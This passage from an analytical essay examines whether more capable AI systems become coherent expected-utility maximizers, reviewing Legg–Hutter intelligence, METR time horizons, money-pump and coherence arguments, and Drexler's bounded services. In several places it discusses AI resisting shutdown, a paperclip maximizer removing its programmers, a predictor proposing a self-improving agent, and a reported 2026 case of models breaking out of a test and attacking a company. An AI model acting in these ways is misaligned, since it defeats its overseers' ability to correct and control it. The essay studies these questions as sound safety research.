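A high score doesn't establish those claims. Leike and Hutter point out that a program can come as close to AIXI's score as we like by storing AIXI's actions for enough initial steps and repeating a single action from then on, because rewards in the distant future count for very little. Legg and Hutter would call even an absurdly large table of stored answers highly intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments, since they care only about how well a machine works. That is reasonable for a measure of performance, but it means that a score near AIXI's is no evidence of consequentialist cognition.

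The score also fails to capture the intelligence of agents with goals of their own, because in this framework the environment supplies the reward. Leike and Hutter observe that the agent with the lowest possible score is AIXI with its reward negated. That agent tries to minimize reward, but it plans exactly as well as AIXI does. A paperclip maximizer that didn't care about the test's rewards might get an unremarkable score and still be very dangerous.

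The same circularity can arise without a formula. Suppose a critic points out that a model reverses its preferences when someone rewords a question, and a defender answers that the model isn't a true general intelligence yet. If the defender would say this even of a system that ran companies and discovered drugs, then coherence is part of what the defender means by "general intelligence". The claim that general intelligences will be coherent is then true by definition, and we learn nothing about machines from it. A defender can avoid this by naming in advance an achievement that would count as general intelligence. Ruthenis did so by forecasting that language models would never invent a new field of science on their own. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues' continuum of machine intelligence, with AIXI at its far end, is informative only if something other than resemblance to AIXI determines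 a system's place on it.

### Reversing a ranking

The score, like AIXI itself, depends on the choice of universal computer. For example, suppose two games each have two buttons and 100 rounds after an opening press. The first gives a reward of 0.01 each time the player switches buttons, and the second gives 0.01 each time the player presses the same button again. An agent that always alternates gets a total reward of 1 in the first game and 0 in the second, while an agent that always repeats gets the reverse.

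Suppose we ignore all other environments, and on some computer the alternating game has a 3-bit program and the repeating game a 5-bit one. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32, so the alternating agent scores 0.125 and the repeating agent about 0.031. On a computer where the program lengths are swapped, the scores are swapped too, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

A smarter agent seems to avoid this problem. Suppose it starts by alternating and switches to repeating if its first attempt earns nothing. It earns 1 in the alternating game and 0.99 in the repeating one, so it scores about 0.156 on the first computer and 0.155 on the other, beating both simpler agents on each. Legg and Hutter had something like this in mind. They admitted that changing the reference computer can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, but expected the effect to be minor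 for very intelligent machines, provided the computers were simple.

The escape depends on the agent being able to recover from a wrong first guess. Leike and Hutter consider an environment in which it can't. Whichever universal computer AIXI uses, the environment can be built so that AIXI's first move leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first move leads to a reward of 1 forever. Suppose this environment gets 99% of the total weight, and the remaining 1% is divided among all environments in their old proportions. The original AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every agent that opens with a different move scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards. The new weighting is still a universal prior, since every environment keeps some weight.

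Leike and Hutter also use the priors that trap AIXI to show that any computable policy scores within any chosen margin of the maximum under some weighting. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Under each weighting, the AIXI defined by that weighting still scores highest, so changing the weights also changes what "closer to the ideal" means.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a problem that doesn't depend on strange computers. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, though almost all environments need more. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text, and the rules of chess take more than that in any ordinary programming language. An agent could therefore score close to the maximum and be helpless in any world complicated enough to contain a chess game. The paper proposes comparing agents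 by a kind of election, in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more there. With infinitely many voters, though, someone has to choose a rule for which groups of environments count as a majority, and there are many such rules.

### Measuring capability some other way

The simplest way to avoid circularity is to measure capability without mentioning ideal agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the research organization METR, does this by introducing the 50% time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs.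 The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

This procedure doesn't refer to utilities or universal priors, so a system could have both a long time horizon and inconsistent preferences. We could therefore rank models by time horizon and count how often each reverses a preference when someone rewords the question. If the higher-ranked models reversed themselves less often, that would support the premise that capability brings systems closer to the ideal. The absence of a trend would be evidence against the premise, whereas the Legg–Hutter definition made any negative result impossible.

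The circularity charge partly applies to METR's measure. Every METR task has a stated goal and an automatic check for success, so the measure favors systems that achieve goals, which is part of the ideal. But the argument is about whether an agent has a single set of preferences across tasks, and an agent can pursue each task's goal competently without having one.

The time horizon also has practical limits. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks than on the clean ones it uses, and has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It adds that an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could do every job.

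Developers also measure a language model's perplexity, which expresses how uncertain the model is, on average, when it assigns probabilities to the pieces of text that might come next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model does as well as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely pieces. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. Perplexity also has an ideal, the perfect predictor described by Solomonoff's theory, and "models with lower perplexity are better predictors" is as empty as the claim about AIXI. But perplexity doesn't measure choices, so whether better predictors make more coherent choices is an open question.

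Perplexity also leaves out part of what makes systems capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't reflect the later stage of training by reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss (another way of expressing perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn rewards, so it is also where one would most expect goal-directed behavior to develop. A test of the limit reply that used perplexity alone might therefore miss the effect it was meant to detect.

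Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure. For example, developers could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would predict ordinary text badly. Pachocki concedes, among other drawbacks, that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, so nobody can say how far a model is from perfect prediction.

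Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any existing measure has meaningful units. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. If we treated the time horizon as a direct measure of capability, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis concludes that these measures can put models in order but can't show how large the gaps are. Order is enough to test whether more capable systems are more coherent, but not to work out how quickly they are approaching an ideal or when they will be near it.

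Economic output has real units, and counting money requires no theory of intelligence. But a model's earnings also depend on its price, its competitors and how fast companies change their habits, so earnings can rise while the model stays the same.

### Other definitions

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. By this standard, a chess program that plays very well because it has practiced on millions of games shows little intelligence, and less than a person who learns to play decently in an afternoon. The table of AIXI's stored moves would score close to zero because all of its skill is built in.

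Consistent preferences are not part of this definition, so one can ask without circularity whether efficient learners tend to have them. Applying the definition requires choosing tasks and deciding what counts as built-in knowledge, and Chollet chose tasks suited to humans. It would still be circular to define the ideal agent as the most efficient possible learner and then claim that more intelligent systems approach that ideal.

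### What a definition is for

Legg and Hutter can answer that they never offered a forecast. They compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which requires the sequence to have no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians apply many tests. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think the right response is to improve the tests and keep the definition. A developer can likewise train a system to pass benchmarks, and a definition that goes beyond any list of benchmarks lets us explain what such a system lacks.

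*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* tested agents on randomly generated programs. Agents that the researchers expected to be more intelligent got higher scores, and this held under minor changes to the reference computer. The researchers add that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is "correct". They also tried only one basic design of computer.

Defenders are right that a definition can be fruitful without being empirical. Leike and Hutter could prove that the Legg–Hutter measure is subjective only because it was exact enough to prove things about. But a fruitful definition doesn't by itself predict anything. Critics of Darwin complained that "survival of the fittest" is empty if the fittest are simply those that survive. Biologists answered by measuring traits as well as survival. During a 1977 drought on one of the Galápagos Islands, finches with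 larger beaks survived more often because they could crack the large, hard seeds that remained. The definition of fitness helped biologists decide what to look for, but they still had to measure the beaks. Similarly, the Legg–Hutter measure can serve as a yardstick for performance or for closeness to AIXI, but a defender who uses it for both must establish the link between capability and coherent choice separately, either by measuring real systems or by arguing that incoherent systems lose out.

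## Does pressure to perform well remove incoherent behavior?

Yudkowsky gives the best-known argument that incoherent systems lose out. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he argues that incoherence is self-defeating, and that the process that makes an agent powerful will remove self-defeating behavior wherever this takes few resources. People should therefore be unable to predict where a powerful agent will be incoherent. If he is right, a defender of the limit reply can link capability to coherence without defining one in terms of the other.

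### Three taxi rides and a switch

A traveler might prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and be willing to pay $50 for a taxi each time. Three rides from Berkeley bring the traveler back to Berkeley, $150 poorer and perhaps ready to set off again. No ranking of the cities fits these preferences, but we can still tell that the traveler has lost out, because the traveler could have stayed put and kept the $150. The example is a variant of one by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose version, in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, passes through Oakland.

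Yudkowsky builds a similar trap for people who break the independence axiom. Many people break it in Allais's lotteries by preferring a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. In Yudkowsky's game, someone rolls two ten-sided dice in turn, with a switch set to A or B. The game pays nothing unless the first die shows a 9. If it does, A pays $1 million for certain, and B pays $5 million unless the second die shows a 0.

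The switch starts at A. Before the first roll, A gives a 10% chance of $1 million and B a 9% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the first die shows a 9, A gives a sure $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million, so the person pays another penny to move it back. Whatever the dice show, the person ends up one or two cents worse off than if they had left the switch at A.

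### What optimization would remove

These losses can disappear without anyone knowing the axioms or diagnosing irrationality. The traveler may notice the wasted money and change habits. An AI's programmers may object to paying for circular taxi rides, and training by reward will favor a version of the system that doesn't take them.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect perfect coherence, because it would take too much computation. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as the same statement combined with another. Suppose an agent gives a difficult mathematical conjecture a probability of 30%. We then ask about the conjecture together with a lemma that helps to prove it, and the agent, which now sees how the proof might go, answers 90%. Its two answers together break the rule, though it wasn't careless in giving either one.

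He therefore claims only that people won't be able to predict any large violation in advance. The agent could find and fix any violation simple enough for us to foresee, and a violation big enough to matter would be worth fixing. Similarly, a club player knows that a grandmaster will make some mistakes but can't say which moves they will be. The comparison is imperfect, since people have found predictable blunders in Go programs that outplay every human. His claim is too weak to support the limit reply, because an agent could be far from any ideal agent and still appear coherent to us if we are worse than it is at finding its errors.

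Yudkowsky lists several loopholes in the argument that pressure to perform well removes incoherence. Training might produce a very capable agent without removing a particular incoherence, although the agent would also have to leave it in place when improving itself. An incoherence might do so little harm that removing it isn't worth even a tiny amount of computing power. The range of possible minds is large enough that some highly optimized designs probably depart from the standard theory, and there may be an undiscovered alternative better than probability theory and expected utility. The argument also fails for an agent that became powerful without much optimization. He advises developers not to make safety depend on an AI becoming coherent unless they have a fallback.

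### Avoiding losses without a utility function

Yudkowsky regards the taxi and the switch as instances of a powerful family of theorems. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the theorems people cite and found none proving that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk making a dominated choice. (A choice is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to utility functions and don't concern losses. Dutch book theorems show that someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, but they put no limits on what the person prefers. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

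Money pump arguments would have to fill this gap separately for each axiom. Thornley thinks they fail for completeness. Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But many people would still prefer neither. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom forbids it.

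One might pump a person with such a gap in two trades. The person owns the egg and a dollar. Someone offers the album in exchange for both, and the person may accept, having no preference against the trade. Then someone offers the egg in exchange for the album. The person may accept that too, ending up with the same egg and one dollar less.

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the person must then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they don't prefer the egg alone to the album. Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance which trades are coming. The rule could do so only by excluding the agent's favorite remaining option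 for being worse than something it turned down earlier. By transitivity, every other remaining option would also be worse than that earlier option, and an agent that saw this coming would have taken the earlier option.

In his 2022 book of money-pump arguments, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson assumes completeness when he argues for the other three axioms, so those arguments don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

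A defender can answer that the rule makes the agent act as if it had a complete ranking, but nobody could work out which ranking from the agent's preferences beforehand. Someone who swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, and then refuses to swap back, acts like someone who prefers the album. The same person might just as easily have kept the egg, and would then have acted like someone who prefers the egg. Some utility function would fit either choice after it was made.

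This matters for predicting whether an AI will resist being switched off. A maximizer that prefers running for another year to being switched off today will give up something to keep running, but an agent with a preferential gap between the two need not.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* urged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem very dumb. Thornley replied, "Working on it." Humans are a partial example. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield hold that such preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life, and they want to revise decision theory to give some advice to people who have them.

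### Is immunity worth the price?

Adam Bales, the first of those three philosophers, has separately questioned whether advanced AI would bother to become immune to money pumps. He notes that nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate the continuity axiom. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, a penny to escape a 1% risk, and a penny to escape any smaller risk. This looks odd, but the agent isn't certain to lose anything overall. An AI that counted the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might choose this way by design.

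For the other axioms, Bales argues, immunity to money pumps is worth less than it seems. An agent loses money to a pump only if someone operates it, and to do that a swindler has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and own the right goods. A swindler who can't do so will try something else. Even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect an agent from fraudsters, who usually feed people false information, or from shrewd investors, who profit from knowing more than the other side.

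Making an AI's preferences consistent also has drawbacks. The same effort could go into teaching it about finance, which might save it more money. Exact maximization is intractable for an agent that describes the world in fine detail, so it would have to think in cruder terms or settle for an approximation. An AI might even have reason to leave its successor incoherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor has to drop one of these preferences, and might come to prefer A to C. It would then spend resources to get A instead of C, though the original AI prefers C.

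Bales also points to institutions that survive hard competition despite circular preferences. Take a company board on which Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each ranking is consistent, but the board votes two to one for X over Y, for Y over Z, and for Z over X. Boards still vote by majority, presumably because the circles seldom do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

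These points are strong against trades that need an adversary but weaker against plain waste. The taxi driver in Yudkowsky's example charges the normal fare, and the traveler loses $150 without anyone knowing or exploiting the traveler's preferences. Bales allows for this sort of pressure. He expects optimization to push AI systems somewhat closer to expected utility maximization, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

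### A utility function for anything

Even if advanced AI did maximize expected utility, we might learn nothing from this about what it would do. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* attributes this objection to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher.

If the traveler makes three decisions in a row, each to ride or to stay, there are eight possible histories. If a utility function assigns 1 to the history in which the traveler rides every time and 0 to the other seven, the traveler who goes around in a circle and loses $150 gets the highest possible utility. We can construct such a function for any agent by assigning 1 to doing what the agent in fact does after each possible history and 0 to doing anything else. Even a robot that twitches at random maximizes a function like this. But we can't write the function down until we know the behavior, so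 we can't use it to predict whether the traveler will take a fourth ride or whether the robot would resist being switched off.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts this reasoning but holds that a system is goal-directed if people can usefully model it as a maximizer. That seems right, because "it is trying to win" is a short description of a chess program that lets us predict its moves in new positions, whereas the twitching robot's utility function is as long as the list of its twitches. But we learn whether such a description is useful by studying the system, not by proving that it is coherent.

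The obvious fix is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, so that being in Berkeley is worth the same however one got there. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objects that this rules out reasonable goals. A musician who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that the rest came before it. The traveler also never returns to exactly the same state, because the traveler is older and remembers the trip. We can call the taxi rides incoherent only if we decide that these differences don't count, and the axioms give no basis for that decision. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor predictor of how real systems behave.

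### Caring only about where one ends up

John Wentworth's *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) shows that coherence rules out a lot if we decide what counts. Wentworth considers a world without chance, in which an agent sees the current state and its action determines the next state. Only the final state has value.

Suppose the traveler can go for free from any of the three cities to any other at every step, and cares only about where the last step ends. If always staying put is optimal, Berkeley must be at least as good as San Francisco and San Jose, because a traveler who starts in Berkeley ends there when they could have gone to either of the others. The same reasoning applies to starting in San Francisco or San Jose, so all three cities must be equally good. Staying put is therefore optimal only for someone who doesn't care which city they end in. The same is true of always moving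 to the next city in the circle, because the last step then ends in a different city depending on where the traveler was, while someone who preferred one city would go there from any of the three.

Wentworth proves that a policy is optimal only for an indifferent agent exactly when its inconsistent choices link all the final states together. The proof doesn't involve anyone offering trades or trying to cheat the agent, which answers the objection that money pumps are rare in real life. The theorem also extends to imperfect agents. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible value, it can choose inconsistently between two states only if their values differ by about ε or less. So a nearly optimal agent can be incoherent only about things that matter little to it.

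The theorem is a toy, as its title indicates. It allows no uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent can't see the whole current state. It also assumes the agent values nothing that happens before the end. If the agent may value what happens along the way, every policy is again optimal for some set of values. Wentworth concludes that if an incoherent system can still be modeled as a maximizer, it must be driven mostly by short-range aims.

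A reader of *A simple toy coherence theorem* asked why anyone should expect a superintelligent AI to belong to this restricted class. In a 2026 online exchange, Yudkowsky answered, in effect, that training supplies the restriction, because an environment that grades later outcomes gives lower scores to strategies that run in circles and would remove any preference for circular histories. As evidence, Yudkowsky cited the July 2026 incident described in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. The attack is good evidence that training can produce systems that pursue an outcome through many steps. It is weaker evidence about whether those systems have one set of preferences across different tasks.

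Another participant in the exchange thought this argument was sound but was about how developers train AI, and that no theorem could replace it. A play-money stock market illustrates the difference. If the teenagers running it cared only about making share prices show their favorite funny numbers, the market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Someone answered that these players would soon run out of money and leave the market to players who wanted money. That is true as long as losing money ends a player's influence. In AI training, the developers decide what counts as losing, and they can reward a system for how it works, such as for not lying, as well as for what it achieves.

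### A pressure without a guarantee

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's point that coherence doesn't exclude any behavior, but argues that it can still make some behavior much more likely, which preserves most of Yudkowsky's argument. The pressure toward coherence can come from the agent itself, which has a reason to reform; from the people or processes that produce it; or from competition with agents that waste less.

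In one of Grace's examples, an AI assistant agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. If the assistant internally wants its user to have both money and a good membership, but weighs the two differently each time, then it is giving away something it values and has a reason to change. This is true even though an observer could call the assistant coherent, since it might like exactly that sequence of purchases.

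The argument depends on what goes on inside the agent. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other hasn't left because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave identically, but we expect the second to drive off eventually. That expectation assumes preferences are more than patterns of choice, which is the mentalistic reading that Okasha favored for describing agents. If a neural network has nothing inside it that works like a preference, the argument doesn't apply to it directly, though its makers may still want to correct it when its behavior wastes their money.

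Grace also guesses that pressure to perform well leaves an agent with roughly its old aims, which it pursues with less waste, so becoming coherent tends to make it more goal-directed. For example, an agent that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is likely to settle on a rate of about twelve. It is very unlikely to discover that it wanted some intricate sequence of trades all along, or something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. This is a plausible conjecture, not a theorem, but it deals with the trivial utility functions better than a theorem could, because it explains why we shouldn't expect agents to have them.

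Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still give incoherent answers to Allais's questions after hundreds of thousands of years, as Grace points out, though engineers have sometimes achieved quickly what took evolution and culture that long. The pressure also seems likely to be uneven, since it acts only where incoherence leads to a loss that the agent or its makers notice. A language model that changes its stated opinion when someone rewords the question usually loses nothing in training. An agent that spends a week on a software project and on Thursday undoes what it built on Monday probably fails the task. If so, coherence should improve within long tasks before it improves across unrelated ones. Researchers can test this prediction on real models.

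## Does solving hard, novel problems require consequentialist reasoning?

Pressure to perform well acts on whatever preferences a system already has. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, have another argument, based on the problems a powerful AI would have to solve. They argue that to find a plan that works in an unfamiliar situation, a system must in effect search through possible courses of action for one that leads to the right outcome. They consider that search consequentialist cognition, whether or not the system knows it is doing it. If they are right, the limit reply does not need theorems about money pumps, because hard problems alone would push AI systems toward the part of the ideal agent that worries people.

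### Plans as paths to outcomes

Yudkowsky defended this claim in a 2021 written dialogue with Ngo. He compared a paperclip maximizer to a faulty time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts, but it would still get rid of its programmers if that led to more paperclips. Whether getting rid of them would have that effect is a fact about the world, so on this view the danger comes from the strength of the search, and the details of the mechanism matter much less. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a participant called John makes the same point, saying that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, though people look for it in the AI that makes the decisions.

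Animals search far less well than a time machine, and Yudkowsky thinks they contain only fragments of the structure. A person put in two different environments finds food in both, so something inside the person must be picking out movements that end in food. Each failed hunt adjusts small parts of a cat's brain, and those parts come to work together to catch mice, probably without the cat imagining how to reach the mouse. Someone who inspected its neurons one by one would find no search in any of them.

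Yudkowsky argues that a system couldn't follow good rules instead of reasoning about consequences, because a simple goal requires complicated behavior in a complicated world. A rule book that worked as well as a planner would be too big to store, like any table that covers every situation. Soares has made the related point that nobody can write down a whole chess game in advance, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies, and that a program of scientific research branches even faster. Such tasks require a system that keeps reasoning as the results come in.

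Soares gives his version of the argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. We wouldn't say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out the oranges someone had put in, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long tasks in the real world keep producing obstacles, and a system that switched to a new target at each one would seldom finish. Soares concludes that being good at long tasks and wanting things are "more-or-less the same fact".

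Some evidence suggests that the two skills go together. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested AI agents on simple generated puzzles meant to measure traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability puzzle correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The result is preliminary, and because newer models tend to be better at everything, many unrelated tests might correlate nearly as well.

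Soares admits that the claim is almost a tautology, which limits what it can prove. If wanting just means reaching a target despite obstacles, then an AI that reliably finishes long projects wants things by definition. Soares also suggests that such an AI will treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle, and that its target may not be the one its developers trained it to pursue, much as humans invented birth control even though evolution shaped them to spread their genes. These further claims are about how the AI behaves beyond the project, and they don't follow from the definition.

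### Ngo's replies

Ngo first gave examples of abilities that don't seem to involve search, such as the visual cortex's impressive ability to recognize objects without choosing among outcomes. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. Ngo then asked why a planning system couldn't just write out plans for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that a plan is by nature a path to an outcome, so asking for a planner that isn't consequentialist is like asking for "nonwet water".

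Ngo next suggested a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer. But if someone gave it the actual world as its next hypothetical, it would become the dangerous kind of planner without any internal change. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* illustrates the worry with a story about a text predictor that has no memory, goals or sense of itself. Someone asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short program that would repeatedly query the predictor for ideas and for code to carry them out, then run that code. The predictor proposes an agent only because an agent is a good answer to the question. In one ending, the user runs the program, which grows into a vast self-improving system. That ending would need a great deal to go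 right, but it is believable that a predictor would propose such a program. A person must also ask the question and run the code, so safety would depend partly on what people do with the answers.

In a later session, Ngo raised a more general objection. Yudkowsky's early writing had emphasized that an AI might improve itself, then use its new abilities to improve itself further. That idea may well have been sound, but AI then advanced a long way by other means, as developers trained ordinary neural networks with far more computing power. Ngo thought consequentialism might turn out the same way. He and Yudkowsky agreed that a large amount of it would be very dangerous, but Ngo thought other factors might decide what happens before AI reaches that point. He claimed that the messiness of the real world predictably makes events depart from any clean abstraction.

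Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that good abstractions still apply in a messy world, though imperfectly. He said his earlier argument about self-improvement was correct, and his mistake was to focus on the wrong subject, since self-improvement was never meant to explain how AI would first reach human level. Ngo answered that an argument becomes incorrect if it depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else will make its subject less relevant, and Yudkowsky accepted that such assumptions should be stated. Ngo seems to be right on this point as far as forecasting goes. A surprise should lower our confidence that the abstraction identifies what will matter first, even though it doesn't refute the abstraction.

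Ngo also expected a long period in which AI would be superhuman at intellectual work without having large-scale aims. He argued that people seek power partly because evolution shaped them in a harsh and social world, and that a system trained to run experiments for a few hours might lose track of its task after a week. Yudkowsky replied that evolution rewarded chipping flint and outwitting rivals, yet the abilities behind those skills were general enough to let people build nuclear power plants. He thought developers who train a system to drive red cars would likewise get one that can drive blue cars, even though someone could in principle build one that can't. Success at theorem-proving wouldn't favor either position, because Ngo expected AI to excel at it without real-world goals and Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended.

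### Many bounded services

The most developed rival picture is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler thinks researchers modeled advanced AI on an idealized human decision maker when they should have looked at how people build and use AI. Developers produce systems that perform tasks. If one of those tasks is developing new AI systems, the collection can eventually do anything, though no single system has general ability or a goal of its own. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services.

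Drexler returns to the example of translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job ends when it has translated the text. Training for quality and efficiency would focus the system on that job, since using computation for anything else would make it less efficient. Drexler therefore expects stronger optimization to confine a system more tightly to its task, whereas Yudkowsky expects it to produce abilities that extend beyond the task.

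Drexler applies the idea to a standard worry, that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Biomedical research consists of many jobs, such as modeling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and allocating money. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers training one system to do all of this as a single task, and patients, doctors and regulators would have a say at many points. Leaders could also keep control of strategy. They will have to let AI direct missile defenses or rapid trading, because people are too slow, but a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also offer excellent options for people to choose from.

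The services still have to search. A system that designs aircraft wings compares many shapes and keeps the best, so it is searching, in Yudkowsky's sense, for inputs that give a high-scoring result. But it scores lift and weight in a model of airflow, which doesn't include the engineers who will read the design or any way to influence them. Yudkowsky allowed that a system confined to one domain might be possible, comparing it to a beaver that builds dams without any general ability to learn, but he thought training would not produce one by default. The disagreement is therefore more about how much of the world the search has to cover than about whether hard problems require search. A model of airflow may be enough to design a wing, but a system planning for a company would do badly if its model left out people, because the relevant outcomes depend on what customers, rivals and regulators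 do.

Critics of Drexler have mostly answered that markets will favor agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that AIs limited to giving information will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than AIs that act and learn for themselves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, adds that companies are trying to make their models act as agents because customers want it. One critic of Branwen's conclusion thinks the two kinds will specialize, with large models trained on fixed data supplying most of the intelligence and agents using them.

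Branwen has been roughly right about the market so far, since companies sell AI agents that work through long software projects with little supervision. This is some evidence against Drexler's expectation that general agents would offer no compelling advantage. But Drexler counted stable agents with bounded tasks as services, and an agent that repairs a program and stops is close to that. Drexler hoped people would have little reason to build agents that have open-ended goals and modify themselves. Still, Drexler conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that several services working together might start to behave like an agent, and that someone will probably build the dangerous kind unless others prevent it.

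### What competence reveals about the world

Choosing actions by their consequences requires some way to predict them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior does not require an internal model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep checking it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a result that seems to rule this out for agents competent at a wide enough range of goals.

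The proof works by asking an agent to choose between goals. Suppose a button opens a door with a fixed probability that we don't know. We ask a robot to press it 100 times and to aim for the door opening either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. Before pressing, the robot has to commit to one of these goals by turning left or right. A competent robot commits to the likelier result. We then repeat the question with other numbers in place of 30. If the robot chooses "more than" for every number up to 29 and "at most" from 30 upward, the door opens about 30% of the time. We learned this only from the robot's choices, so its behavior must contain the information.

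The general theorem concerns goals made of up to *n* steps in sequence, with alternatives allowed. The agent needn't be perfect. It has to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If *P* is the true probability that some action in some state leads to a particular next state, then the estimate $\hat{P}$ recovered from the agent's choices satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

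For a door that opens 30% of the time, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle goals of 101 steps yields an estimate of that probability accurate to within about 0.065. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, but handles 10,001 steps, yields an estimate accurate to within about 0.02. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge to handle long goals, even if it usually fails. But if the door jams once in a thousand presses, the perfect 101-step agent could be wrong about the probability of jamming by more than four times its true value, so it may never have learned that the door jams.

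Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next moment without containing any information about the probabilities of outcomes. For example, a robot told to open the door at once should press the button whether the chance that this works is 10% or 90%.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All these agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

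The theorem makes strict assumptions about the world. The agent sees everything, there are finitely many states, the rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The last condition rules out irreversible events, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that someone might switch off for good, or the traps that make the choice of prior matter for AIXI. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the other conditions and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

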